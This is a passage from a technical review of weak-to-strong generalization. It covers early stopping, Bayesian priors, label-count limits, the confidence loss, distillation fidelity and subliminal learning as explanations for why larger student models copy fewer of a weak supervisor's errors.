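With unlimited weak labels, a wide student would learn everything in the supervisor's predictions, including the noise, while a narrower student lacks the capacity to do so. When labels are limited, the penalty on large weights can similarly restrict what the student learns, even if the student isn't narrower.

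Even where the student has to be wider than its supervisor, either the penalty or a limited number of weak labels must limit it to effectively fitting fewer directions. If it fits as many or more, its error falls no faster than the supervisor's. Width alone therefore doesn't help a student avoid its supervisor's errors, which agrees with the argument about capacity.

These results are hard to apply to the size trend in language models. Both models in this theory draw their features from the same random source, so a wider student has more features of the same kind. A larger language model learns its features from text, and they may be better as well as more numerous. The exponents also describe what happens as the supervisor's training data grows, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and enlarged the student.

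The language-model students also had more capacity than their supervisors, so if they were fitting fewer directions, something other than capacity must have limited the fit. In ordinary finetuning, that could be the small number of labels and passes over the data, or what the student had already learned in pretraining.

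## Limited data and what the student already believes

A pretrained student may need only a few labels to identify its task, but many more to learn its supervisor's errors. If training ends between those two points, the student will do the task well and copy only some of the errors. This could explain why larger students copy fewer errors, if extra pretraining helps a model more with the task than with predicting a small model's mistakes.

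### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The best evidence that students learn the task first comes from reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall during training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the student was only a little larger, accuracy usually rose throughout the run.

The students' accuracy fell before they had seen any comparison twice, so they are unlikely to have overfitted in the usual way, by memorising repeated examples. They were probably learning a pattern in the weak labels that carried over to new comparisons, and the supervisor's errors are the obvious candidate.

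The team estimated the damage by stopping each run at its most accurate point, as judged by correct labels:

| Setting | Compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | The end of training | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | The end of training | About 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping where the student best matches held-out weak labels | About 10 points |

These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy accuracy measurements is partly luck. Still, five points is a lot in reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Stopping at the best point and the extra finetuning on the text of chat replies together raised reward modelling PGR to between 30% and 40%.

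### Drifting towards the labels

The largest students overfit most to the weak labels but agreed least with their supervisors' errors. These findings can both be true because a student's agreement with those errors at the end of training depends on how much it agreed at the start, as well as how much training changed it. In this table, which uses invented figures, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and both students match 90% of its right answers.

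| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Error agreement at its most accurate point | 68% | 40% |
| Error agreement at the end of training | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy at its most accurate point | 66.8% | 78% |
| Accuracy at the end of training | 66% | 72% |

Late in training, the larger student's agreement with the weaker model's errors rises by 15 points and the smaller student's by only two, but the larger student's agreement still ends 15 points lower. The larger student understands the task better when this rise begins, and training ends before its agreement reaches the smaller student's level.

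If this is what happened in the OpenAI experiments, the trend with size depends partly on how long the students trained. With more labels, the larger student's error agreement might keep rising until it matched the smaller one's. The published curves of agreement during training compare kinds of error, not sizes of student, so they don't show whether this would happen. Training students of several sizes for longer, on more weak labels, would show whether their error agreement converges.

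### Weighing the labels against a prior

EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong generalization in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, then favours the hypotheses that predict the data best. On this reading, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student gives the truth a higher prior.

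A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two could balance. Suppose the supervisor gives hard labels to two-choice questions and gets 40% of them wrong. One hypothesis is that the labels are the truth plus random noise, which gives an average loss of 0.673 nats per label, as calculated earlier (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A rival hypothesis copies the supervisor, errors included, and correctly predicts 90% of its labels, for an average loss of 0.325 nats. Each label therefore favours the copying hypothesis by about 0.348 nats on average.

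If the prior favors the truth over the copying hypothesis by 1,000 nats, it takes about 2,900 labels (1,000/0.348) for the copying hypothesis to become more probable. If the prior favors the truth by only 20 nats, which makes it about 485 million times as probable at the outset, 58 labels are enough.

The student also has to discover what the task is. We can model this with a third hypothesis, that the labels are coin flips, which starts five nats ahead of the truth. The coin-flip hypothesis has a log loss of 0.693 nats per label, so each label from a 60% supervisor favours the truth over coin flips by only 0.020 nats on average. The table shows when the truth leads, again assuming that the copying hypothesis predicts 90% of the labels.

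| Supervisor's accuracy | Head start of truth over copying | When the truth leads |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 nats | From about 250 to 2,900 labels |
| 60% | 20 nats | Never |
| 80% | 1,000 nats | From about 26 to 5,700 labels |
| 80% | 20 nats | From about 26 to 114 labels |

A more accurate supervisor helps because its labels identify the task sooner and the student has less to gain from learning the supervisor's errors. In the second row, the copying hypothesis overtakes guessing after 68 labels, long before the truth would have, so that student would never go through a period of good generalization.

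Copying also takes longer to take over when the errors are less predictable. If the copying hypothesis predicted only 65% of the 60%-accurate supervisor's labels, its advantage would shrink to 0.026 nats per label, and a head start of 1,000 nats against it would last about 39,000 labels. A student could therefore finish a short finetuning run without copying most errors that are partly predictable but hard to learn.

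Real finetuning is only loosely Bayesian. A supervisor's errors probably follow many separate patterns, some much easier to learn than others, so copying is not a single hypothesis that a student adopts all at once. A student would learn the easy patterns first, and copying would grow gradually, which is closer to what the training curves show.

The head start can explain the trend with size only if it is longer for larger models. That is plausible if extra pretraining mainly improves a model's grasp of the task. But pretraining could also shorten the head start by making the supervisor easier to predict, as it might when the supervisor is a person and the student has read a lot of human writing.

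In principle, one could keep the truth ahead by reducing the weight of later labels fast enough that their total evidence for copying never exceeded the head start. But nobody knows how to measure the head start in a real language model.

### What large models bring to the task

Experiments with prompting suggest that the largest models need very little data to identify a task. Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no finetuning. Models of most sizes did poorly on the seven language tasks tested, but the largest were competitive with copies finetuned on correct labels on many of them. Five examples can hardly teach a model to judge ethics or answer science questions, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

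Results were similar when the five examples had weak labels. Small students did badly, but the largest matched or beat students given ordinary finetuning on weak labels. A supervisor with 60% accuracy would mislabel two of the five examples on average, too few to reveal a pattern in its errors. However, the pretraining data may have contained questions much like the test questions, which would make prompting look more effective than it would be on an unfamiliar task.

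Finetuning on weak labels can also bring out knowledge that the student's final answers don't fully use. The team trained simple linear classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the original model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
| The same classifier after finetuning the model on weak labels | 78% |
| Finetuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

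The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly supervised students' own answers. So the weak labels made the right answers easier to find inside the students, even though their outputs repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

The amount of pretraining matters separately from model size. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining, from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Students that started from early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints began to succeed fairly abruptly, and their success correlated with how well linear classifiers could read concepts from the model's internal activity. These experiments measured accuracy, so they support the idea that a student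 needs prior knowledge but don't show whether more pretraining reduces copying of the supervisor's errors.

Yao and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which the student starts either at random or near the truth. From a random start, a student fails to learn a hard task even from correct labels. Near the truth, let *r* be the student's distance from it. The average pull of training towards the truth is then at least

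μ*r*² − φ*r*

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can push it off course. The expression is positive as long as *r* is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, for example, training keeps pulling the student closer until it is about 0.2 away, after which the bias can cancel the pull.

In this model, the student's accuracy rises and then levels off, with no later fall. Accuracy would fall, as it does in reward modelling, only if the student learned the truth and the errors at different speeds.

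### What early stopping leaves out

The analysis in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) centers on different learning speeds. The supervisor is a narrow random-feature network, and the student is a very wide one. The supervisor makes the best predictions its few features allow, and the student then learns from an unlimited supply of the supervisor's labels.

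The student learns some directions in the data faster than others. By time *t*, it has learned a share

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

of what the supervisor predicts in a given direction, where λ is the strength of that direction in the student's features. The truth lies in strong directions. The supervisor has too few features to represent it cleanly, so some of its predictions spill over into weak directions, where they are pure error. A student that stops at the right time has learned the strong directions and very little of the spillover.

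Suppose the truth has an average squared value of 1 and lies in a direction with λ = 1, and the supervisor's squared error is 0.30. A supervisor that makes the best use of its features will give the true direction 70% of the right weight. That accounts for 0.09 of its error (0.3 squared), and the other 0.21 is spillover. If the spillover lies in directions with λ = 0.01, the student's progress looks like this:

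| Training time | Distance from the supervisor's labels | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.174 |
| 500 | Less than 0.001 | 0.297 |

The student gets steadily closer to the weak labels, but its error against the truth falls and then rises. Someone who could see only those labels would have no reason to stop at time 5. If training continued indefinitely, the student would copy the supervisor exactly and have an error of 0.30.

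Even at its best, the student in this example inherits the error of 0.09 in the true direction. Medvedev and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. If *L* is the supervisor's squared error, with the truth scaled as in the example, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3*L*) − √(1 − *L*))² / 4

which is never less than three-quarters of *L*². A supervisor with an error of 0.30 can't produce a student with an error below 0.073. If the supervisor has barely learned the task and has an error of 0.90, the student's error is at least 0.65. Letting each student teach another doesn't remove the problem, because the error of every student in the chain stays above a quarter of *L*².

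The student in this theory has no pretraining. Its only advantage is that the truth lies in the directions it learns fastest. That makes the result quite general, but it leaves out what pretraining is supposed to contribute. Under this theory, a larger language model would copy its supervisor's errors less if pretraining strengthened the directions that matter for the task relative to those that carry the errors.

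Results from small theoretical models may overstate the importance of stopping training early. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image classifiers hardly benefit from it, even when many of their training labels are random. Their accuracy on new images was highest when they had memorised every wrong label. But random labels have no pattern that a classifier could apply to new images, so memorising them may do little harm. Stopping at the right time did help the OpenAI students, which is a further sign that their supervisors' errors were partly predictable.

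### Penalties on large weights

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, can also keep a student from fitting its labels exactly. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when such a penalty lets a student outperform its supervisor. In their simplest case, both models are linear, use the same features and have a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from noisy but otherwise correct labels, and its best penalty is

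λ* = σ² × (number of features / number of training examples)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² is 0.5 and the supervisor has 200 features and 400 examples, its best penalty is 0.25.

A supervisor whose penalty is below the best value fits too much of the noise, and a student with its own penalty can correct some of that. If the supervisor's penalty is already at or above the best value, the student has nothing to correct and can never do better than the supervisor. Which student penalties help also depends on the number of weak labels. When the student has more labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty will help. When it has fewer, the penalty must fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

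A student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better because it limits the influence of the features that matter least. Moniri and Hassani suggest that good pretraining might have a similar effect. They also analysed a task with an easy part that was specific to it and a hard part that it shared with many other tasks. The supervisor could learn only the easy part. A student that already knew the hard part from pretraining learned the easy part from the weak labels without forgetting the hard part.

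Burns and colleagues tried three explicit forms of regularisation: stronger weight penalties, random deactivation of parts of the network (dropout), and LoRA, which restricts finetuning to small, simple changes in each layer. None brought a significant improvement. They note that their students were already poor at imitating the weak labels, so regularisation might be more useful for students that can imitate those labels well.

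Adding random noise to the weak labels also failed to make the students more accurate, although it made them reproduce the labels less well, especially early in training. Methods that reduce copying help only if they reduce it more for the supervisor's errors than for its correct answers.

### The number of weak labels

A shortage of labels can limit copying even without a penalty or early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a linear supervisor and student with the same *p* features and the same training rule. The student trains until it fits its *m* weak labels exactly. If *m* is at least *p*, the labels determine every weight and the student copies the supervisor exactly.

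With fewer labels than features, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the student ends up with the smallest overall. As a result, it keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. With 1,000 features and 300 labels, it keeps 30% on average, but more in directions where the data vary a lot and less elsewhere. If the truth is concentrated in the high-variance directions and the supervisor's errors are more spread out, the student loses more of the error than of the truth and can outperform its supervisor. If the data vary equally in all directions, it loses both at the same rate and has no such advantage.

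An intermediate number of labels, *m*, usually works best. With too few, the student learns too little of the task, and as *m* approaches *p* it copies everything, including the supervisor's errors. The width of the useful range depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next and on how noisy the supervisor's training data were. Some cases have two separate useful ranges, one with a handful of labels and another with a number comparable to *p*.

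The upper end of this range fits the language-model tests in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, where larger students lost their advantage once data was plentiful. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function and will match it everywhere once it has seen enough of the teacher's outputs.

OpenAI's students had far more parameters than weak labels, so a shortage of labels could well have limited their copying. It is less clear that the shortage could explain why larger students copied less. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a student with more random features than its supervisor. When labels were the scarcer resource, their number determined how much of the supervisor's error the student copied, and adding features only made the student's estimates less noisy. In this model, a student with more features but the same number of labels doesn't filter out more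 of the errors.

More weak labels can also help, even when the supervisor has learned from so few examples that it is barely better than chance. Wu and Sahai (2025) analysed this case for two-choice tasks in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. The student can represent the supervisor's function and fits every weak label exactly. With too few labels, it also performs near chance, but beyond a certain number its accuracy approaches 100%. This happens because its features emphasise the direction that determines the correct answer more strongly than the supervisor's do. The slight signal in the labels adds up along that direction over many examples, while the errors stay spread over a huge number of other directions.

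This does not contradict the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because that limit concerns squared error. Wu and Sahai count right and wrong answers, and an answer can be right even when the squared error is large. The supervisors' errors also have different causes, since Medvedev and colleagues' supervisor has too few features and Wu and Sahai's has too few training examples.

Here too, more labels help only up to a point. Wu and Sahai's proof holds only if there aren't too many weak labels, and they expect the student to imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features.

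### The confidence loss

The most successful method that Burns and colleagues tried changes the training loss so that the student's own judgement counts as well as the supervisor's. As before, let *w* be the supervisor's probability for "yes" and *p* the student's. The student's current answer is *h*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The new loss is

(1 − α) × CE(*w*, *p*) + α × CE(*h*, *p*)

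where CE is the cross-entropy loss of *p* against the given target, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. This is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target of (1 − α)*w* + α*h*.

If the supervisor wrongly puts 70% on "yes" and the student puts 10%, the ordinary loss would pull the student towards 70%. With α = 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 70%, or 17.5%, so the student can keep answering "no". Even a completely certain supervisor could raise the target only to 25%.

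The same term can make a mistake worse. If the student already leans towards "yes" on this question, the target becomes 92.5%, which pushes it further towards the wrong answer. The method therefore works only if the student's early judgements are mostly right, which requires the student to learn the task before it learns to copy the weaker model's errors.

The weight α rises from zero to its full value (0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others) over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the labels. The cutoff between "yes" and "no" also moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which stops the student from drifting towards a single answer. This adjustment suits balanced two-choice questions but not tasks with many possible answers, such as chess.

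On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its errors. The students also overfit less. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points under the ordinary loss but only about five under the confidence loss.

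These results fit the idea that large students know more than their answers show after ordinary finetuning. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, which makes sense if they had less knowledge to fall back on. The confidence loss also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. A large student's own judgement may be unreliable on those datasets.

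EleutherAI found much weaker effects with its Llama student and Qwen supervisor. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, and 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Those tests took the size of the differences into account, so their results suggest that the confidence loss did worse by relatively large margins on the other five datasets.

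EleutherAI also tried several other ways of relying more on the student's prior knowledge:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Relabel the data with the trained student, then train a fresh copy, for two rounds | No consistent improvement |
| Penalise the student for being uncertain | Not convincingly better than the ordinary loss |
| Train only on examples where the student is unsure | Not convincingly better than the ordinary loss |
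| Use simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to answer questions, relabel data or remove suspect labels | Mostly worse than ordinary training |

EleutherAI points out that after many rounds of relabelling, the student might settle on whatever pattern is most prominent to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

The negative results may have occurred because ordinary finetuning had already brought out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. The student may also have been too small for the methods to help. In OpenAI's own results, the confidence loss made little difference for models of roughly these sizes, and overfitting was a problem mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

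## Why one network is hard to copy into another

The previous explanations imply that a student would match its supervisor if it trained on enough data for long enough. Alternatively, neural networks may be bad at reproducing one another, as Burns and colleagues suggest. They cite two older studies of knowledge distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs. In both studies, students failed to match their teachers despite having the capacity to do so.

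Engineers who distil a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) often soften the teacher's probabilities with a setting called the temperature. On a two-choice question, a temperature of 4 replaces the odds with their fourth root. If the teacher puts 90% on one answer (odds of 9 to 1), the training target becomes about 63% (odds of 1.73 to 1). This gives less likely answers more weight in the student's training.

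### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches its teacher. They measured fidelity by how often the student and teacher agreed on test items and by the average KL divergence between the two networks' probabilities.

Copying worked well in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained to read handwritten digits on 200 examples, and it was about 85% accurate. An identical student trained on the teacher's labels for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of this data, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have repeated at least 14 of every 15 of the teacher's errors.

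The results were different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. A student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with thousands of artificial images added to the student's training data. Adding more of these images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's.

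Agreement was somewhat higher when the teacher was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. With five networks and softened labels, agreement was 84.5% using ordinary training images and 86% using the best of the altered images the team tried. But students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own student did. Like the strong ceiling, this suggests that much of the agreement came from the student and teacher both being good at the task.

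Stanton and colleagues also tested networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Because there are only two choices, the earlier formulas give the share of right answers matched and errors repeated:

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | Right answers matched | Errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 92% | 65% |
| Three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 93% | 74% |
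| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 94% | 77% |

The student in the first row had the same architecture as its teacher but repeated only about 65% of the teacher's errors. A mid-sized student on OpenAI's language tasks repeated a similar share, roughly 70%, so copying can be this incomplete even when the student and teacher are the same size. Students repeated more of an ensemble's errors, perhaps because averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one network and leaves those that any similar network would make.

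### The case for optimisation

A student with the same architecture as its teacher has enough capacity to copy it, so low fidelity must have another cause. Stanton and colleagues considered two possibilities. The student might see too few labels to learn how the teacher behaves on new inputs, or training might fail to find weights that match the teacher even on the training data.

They found that training often failed in this way. With 50,000 artificial images added, a ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 95% of its training data. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, agreement fell to about 60%.

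Longer training helped only a little. In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. Switching to another common training algorithm lowered the agreement.

A perfect solution existed, because the student could have the same weights as the teacher. The team started students at various mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the students still matched the teacher poorly after training. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Training reached the teacher's function only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights.

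This is good evidence that optimisation limits copying, but optimisation is not the only cause of low fidelity. With ordinary images, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training data and still disagreed with them on many test images. Students trained on the most heavily altered images agreed with their teachers least on the training data, but they agreed more on test images than students trained with several milder alterations. More varied data gives the student more information about its teacher but is also harder to fit.

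In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the weak-to-strong students also failed to match many of the wrong labels they had trained on. However, the confidence term in their loss discouraged copying, so this was not purely a failure of optimisation.

### Whether larger students copy worse

Difficulty in copying can explain OpenAI's trend only if copying gets harder as the student gets larger. Stanton and colleagues found limited evidence of the opposite. When they kept an ensemble teacher fixed and made the student deeper, the student's agreement with the teacher on test data rose by two or three percentage points, although going from 56 to 110 layers seems to have improved only accuracy.

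These experiments differ from OpenAI's in several ways that could affect the trend:

| | Image students of Stanton and colleagues | OpenAI students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Usually random | Pretrained |
| Size compared with the teacher | Similar, or a few times deeper | Up to millions of times more pretraining compute |
| Passes over the data | Usually 300 | 1 to 5 |
| Examples labelled by the teacher | Mostly ones it had trained on | Ones it had not trained on |

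The starting weights may matter most. A student with random weights starts with no information about the task, while a large pretrained student may already be close to the right answers and far from the supervisor's. If training tends to settle near its starting point, larger students could copy the supervisor less because they start further from it. The optimisation explanation would then depend on prior knowledge, much as the Bayesian account does.

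Researchers could test this by training students of several sizes for many more passes than usual, then measuring how often each matches the weak model's labels on the training examples. If larger students still matched fewer of the wrong labels, optimisation would be a likely cause. If they matched those labels but didn't repeat the weak model's errors on new examples, the cause would have to be how they generalise.

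### Students that outperform identical teachers

The other study that Burns and colleagues cite is *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018). Furlanello's team trained image classifiers called DenseNets, then trained new networks of the same design on the originals' outputs, starting from different random weights. On CIFAR-100, the students' error rates were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers' at all four sizes tested.

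These students must have disagreed with their teachers on some images, but a student can gain one percentage point of accuracy by disagreeing on only 1% of images. Furlanello and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement, so their results are weaker evidence that networks are hard to copy.

They also trained one DenseNet on the outputs of less accurate networks of another type, which is closer to weak-to-strong training. The same DenseNet reached 82.3% when trained on correct labels, and the PGR figures below use that as the ceiling.

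| Teacher's parameters | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 70.0% | 75.1% | 0.41 |
| 1.5 million | 74.7% | 81.5% | 0.90 |
| 9 million | 79.1% | 82.5% | 1.05 |
| 36 million | 80.9% | 83.2% | 1.65 |

These figures are much better than most of OpenAI's, but the labels were probably much better too. The teachers labelled images they had trained on, and Furlanello and colleagues note that teachers usually reach about 100% accuracy on those. The soft labels gave students mostly correct answers, along with information about which images were ambiguous. The smallest teacher may not have fit all its training images, which could be why its student did worst.

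Furlanello and colleagues' small language models also outperformed identical teachers, but only when the students had the correct labels as well. They suggest the students needed those labels because the language teachers had not fitted their own training data nearly as well. OpenAI's students had no correct labels.

### Deviations that follow a pattern

Students differ from their teachers in systematic ways. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the two networks' confidence on individual examples in more than 20 settings. On image tasks, students were often less confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers were unsure, while on most language tasks they were more confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers were already confident. These differences appeared even when the two networks had the same architecture.

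Nagarajan and colleagues trace these exaggerations to the same differences in learning speed that Medvedev and colleagues studied. In a linear model, the student learns only a share of what the teacher has learned in each direction. If the teacher trains for time *T* and the student for time *t*, the student ends up with this share of a direction with strength λ:

(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

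Suppose the teacher and student both train for a time of 3. In a direction with λ = 1, the teacher learns 95% and the student 90%. In a direction with λ = 0.1, the teacher learns 26% and the student only 7%. If the teacher instead stopped when it had learned 90% of the strong direction, it would already have learned 21% of the weak one, so stopping it earlier would not have the same effect.

This can filter out errors that lie in weak directions. When the team gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, teachers had low confidence in those labels and students had even less. A ResNet-56 student was about 3% more accurate than its teacher, which had the same architecture. But the student also loses anything correct that the teacher had only partly learned. Distillation helped when the teacher had fitted all its training images but hurt when it had fitted only half of them.

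Deviating from the teacher therefore doesn't always improve the student. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between fidelity and performance for language models. Distillation made students' reasoning more like the teacher's than ordinary finetuning did, but the students that matched the teacher most closely were not reliably the most accurate.

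Nagarajan and colleagues' account gives no reason for larger students to copy their supervisors less closely, unless the directions that carry the supervisor's errors are relatively weaker in larger students. But their findings make OpenAI's cross-entropy results harder to interpret. If larger students exaggerate their supervisors' confidence more, part of the rise in loss may come from that exaggeration rather than from different answers. The fall in agreement would still need explaining.

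### When the student is the stronger model

Most distillation research uses students no larger than their teachers, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* covers both larger and smaller ones. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the students learned from random starting weights. The researchers fitted a formula to nearly 700 training runs:

student's loss = teacher's loss + *M* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

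Both losses measure how well the models predict real text. *N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *M* is a positive factor that depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training.

According to this formula, larger students end up closer to their teacher's loss, the opposite of OpenAI's trend. With the fitted values (α = 0.321 and γ = 0.764) and unlimited data, a student ten times larger would have a gap at least 43% smaller. The added term is always positive, so the formula can't represent the larger students that outperformed their teachers when data was limited.

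The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the student's outputs and the teacher's. For a given student, it grew as the teacher became more capable. Weaker teachers were easier to copy, so a student should find it easier to copy a teacher much less capable than itself. But these students had no earlier training that could lead them to disagree with a weak teacher.

### Whether a shared starting point matters

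A student's starting weights could also affect how closely it matches its teacher. Stanton and colleagues tested this by giving a 20-layer student the same random weights its teacher had started from. The student agreed with its teacher on 77.1% of test examples, compared with 77.2% for students that started from different random weights.

A shared pretrained model can make much more difference, according to research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, when a teacher that names cats as its favourite animal generates sequences of numbers, a student trained only on those numbers may start naming cats too. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student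 with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to have a shared start, but can be much stronger when they do. They trained small Pythia models on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal. They then measured how much more likely each student became to name that animal, compared with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

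| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |

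In another model family, OLMo, sharing the starting weights mattered no more than sharing the pretraining text, but transfer was again strongest when both models came from the same pretrained model. The advantage also depends on the training method. Pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for text the students had generated.

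The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised a model's rate of naming wolves from 9% to 50% with one LoRA setting. The rate was only 13% when they removed the standard opening instructions the model had seen in training. They found no transfer when they finetuned all the weights, although Tang and colleagues found some in a small Pythia model.

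In OpenAI's experiments, a student the same size as its supervisor would have started from the same pretrained model, which might raise its agreement with the supervisor. Larger students can't share a smaller model's weights, so a shared starting point could explain a drop in agreement between the same-size student and the next size up, but not a continuing fall among larger students.

Subliminal learning also gives little reason to expect larger or better-trained students to resist copying. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed on a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. In the number experiments, students taken from later in pretraining generally absorbed more from the same teacher. But an animal preference doesn't compete with a correct answer the student already knows, so more pretraining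 could make a model better at absorbing preferences and still make it less likely to copy factual errors.

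## Cases where larger models copy better

In several other kinds of test, larger models have been better than smaller ones at reproducing wrong answers and human opinions. These results don't all bear equally on the OpenAI trend, because a model can know what a person would answer without giving that answer itself. It helps to keep three abilities apart:

| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Knowing what a person would say | Ask the model to estimate how people will answer a question |
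| Saying it when asked | Tell the model to answer as a particular person would |
| Saying it after finetuning on human labels | Finetune the model on people's answers, then give it new questions without mentioning people |

OpenAI's students were in the situation in the last row, but with a small model in place of the people. Their data included no instruction to imitate anyone. Large models could be better at estimating or acting out people's answers and still pick up fewer errors from finetuning. The two are related, though, because a model can't repeat people's errors on new questions unless it can predict them.

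### Wrong labels in the prompt

In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a team at Google, tested what happens when the examples contradict what the models learned in training. With film reviews, for instance, the team labelled every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples of each class, and the team scored the models' answers to new questions against the true labels.

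On a two-choice task with every label flipped, each wrong answer matches the flipped label, so error agreement is 100% minus accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. Small models changed their answers much less, and their accuracy often stayed at or above 50%.

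Some large models were exceptions. Accuracy fell only to about chance for GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. The same was true of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with instruction tuning (further finetuning on tasks phrased as instructions), even at 540 billion parameters. Greater size improved models' ability to follow flipped labels, but instruction tuning made them less likely to do so.

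Larger models probably copy flipped labels better partly because they know more of the right answers. A model can match a flipped label simply by working out the true answer and giving the other one. A model that is right 90% of the time can match 90% of flipped labels this way, while one that is right 60% of the time can match only 60%. A weak supervisor gets only some questions wrong, so a model can't tell which ones from the true answers alone.

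Larger models were also better at learning meaningless labels. When the Google team replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better. This suggests larger models are better at learning from examples in general, which should help them copy any error with a pattern they can find.

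In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the flipped-label test with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy again fell further for larger models, both with and without instruction tuning. To explain this, they analysed a simple network that learns from examples in its prompt. A small version uses only the strongest features of the input, while a larger one also uses weaker features and so picks up more noise. This may explain why larger models are more sensitive to a few wrong labels, but it fits less well when every label is flipped, because the examples then follow a consistent pattern.

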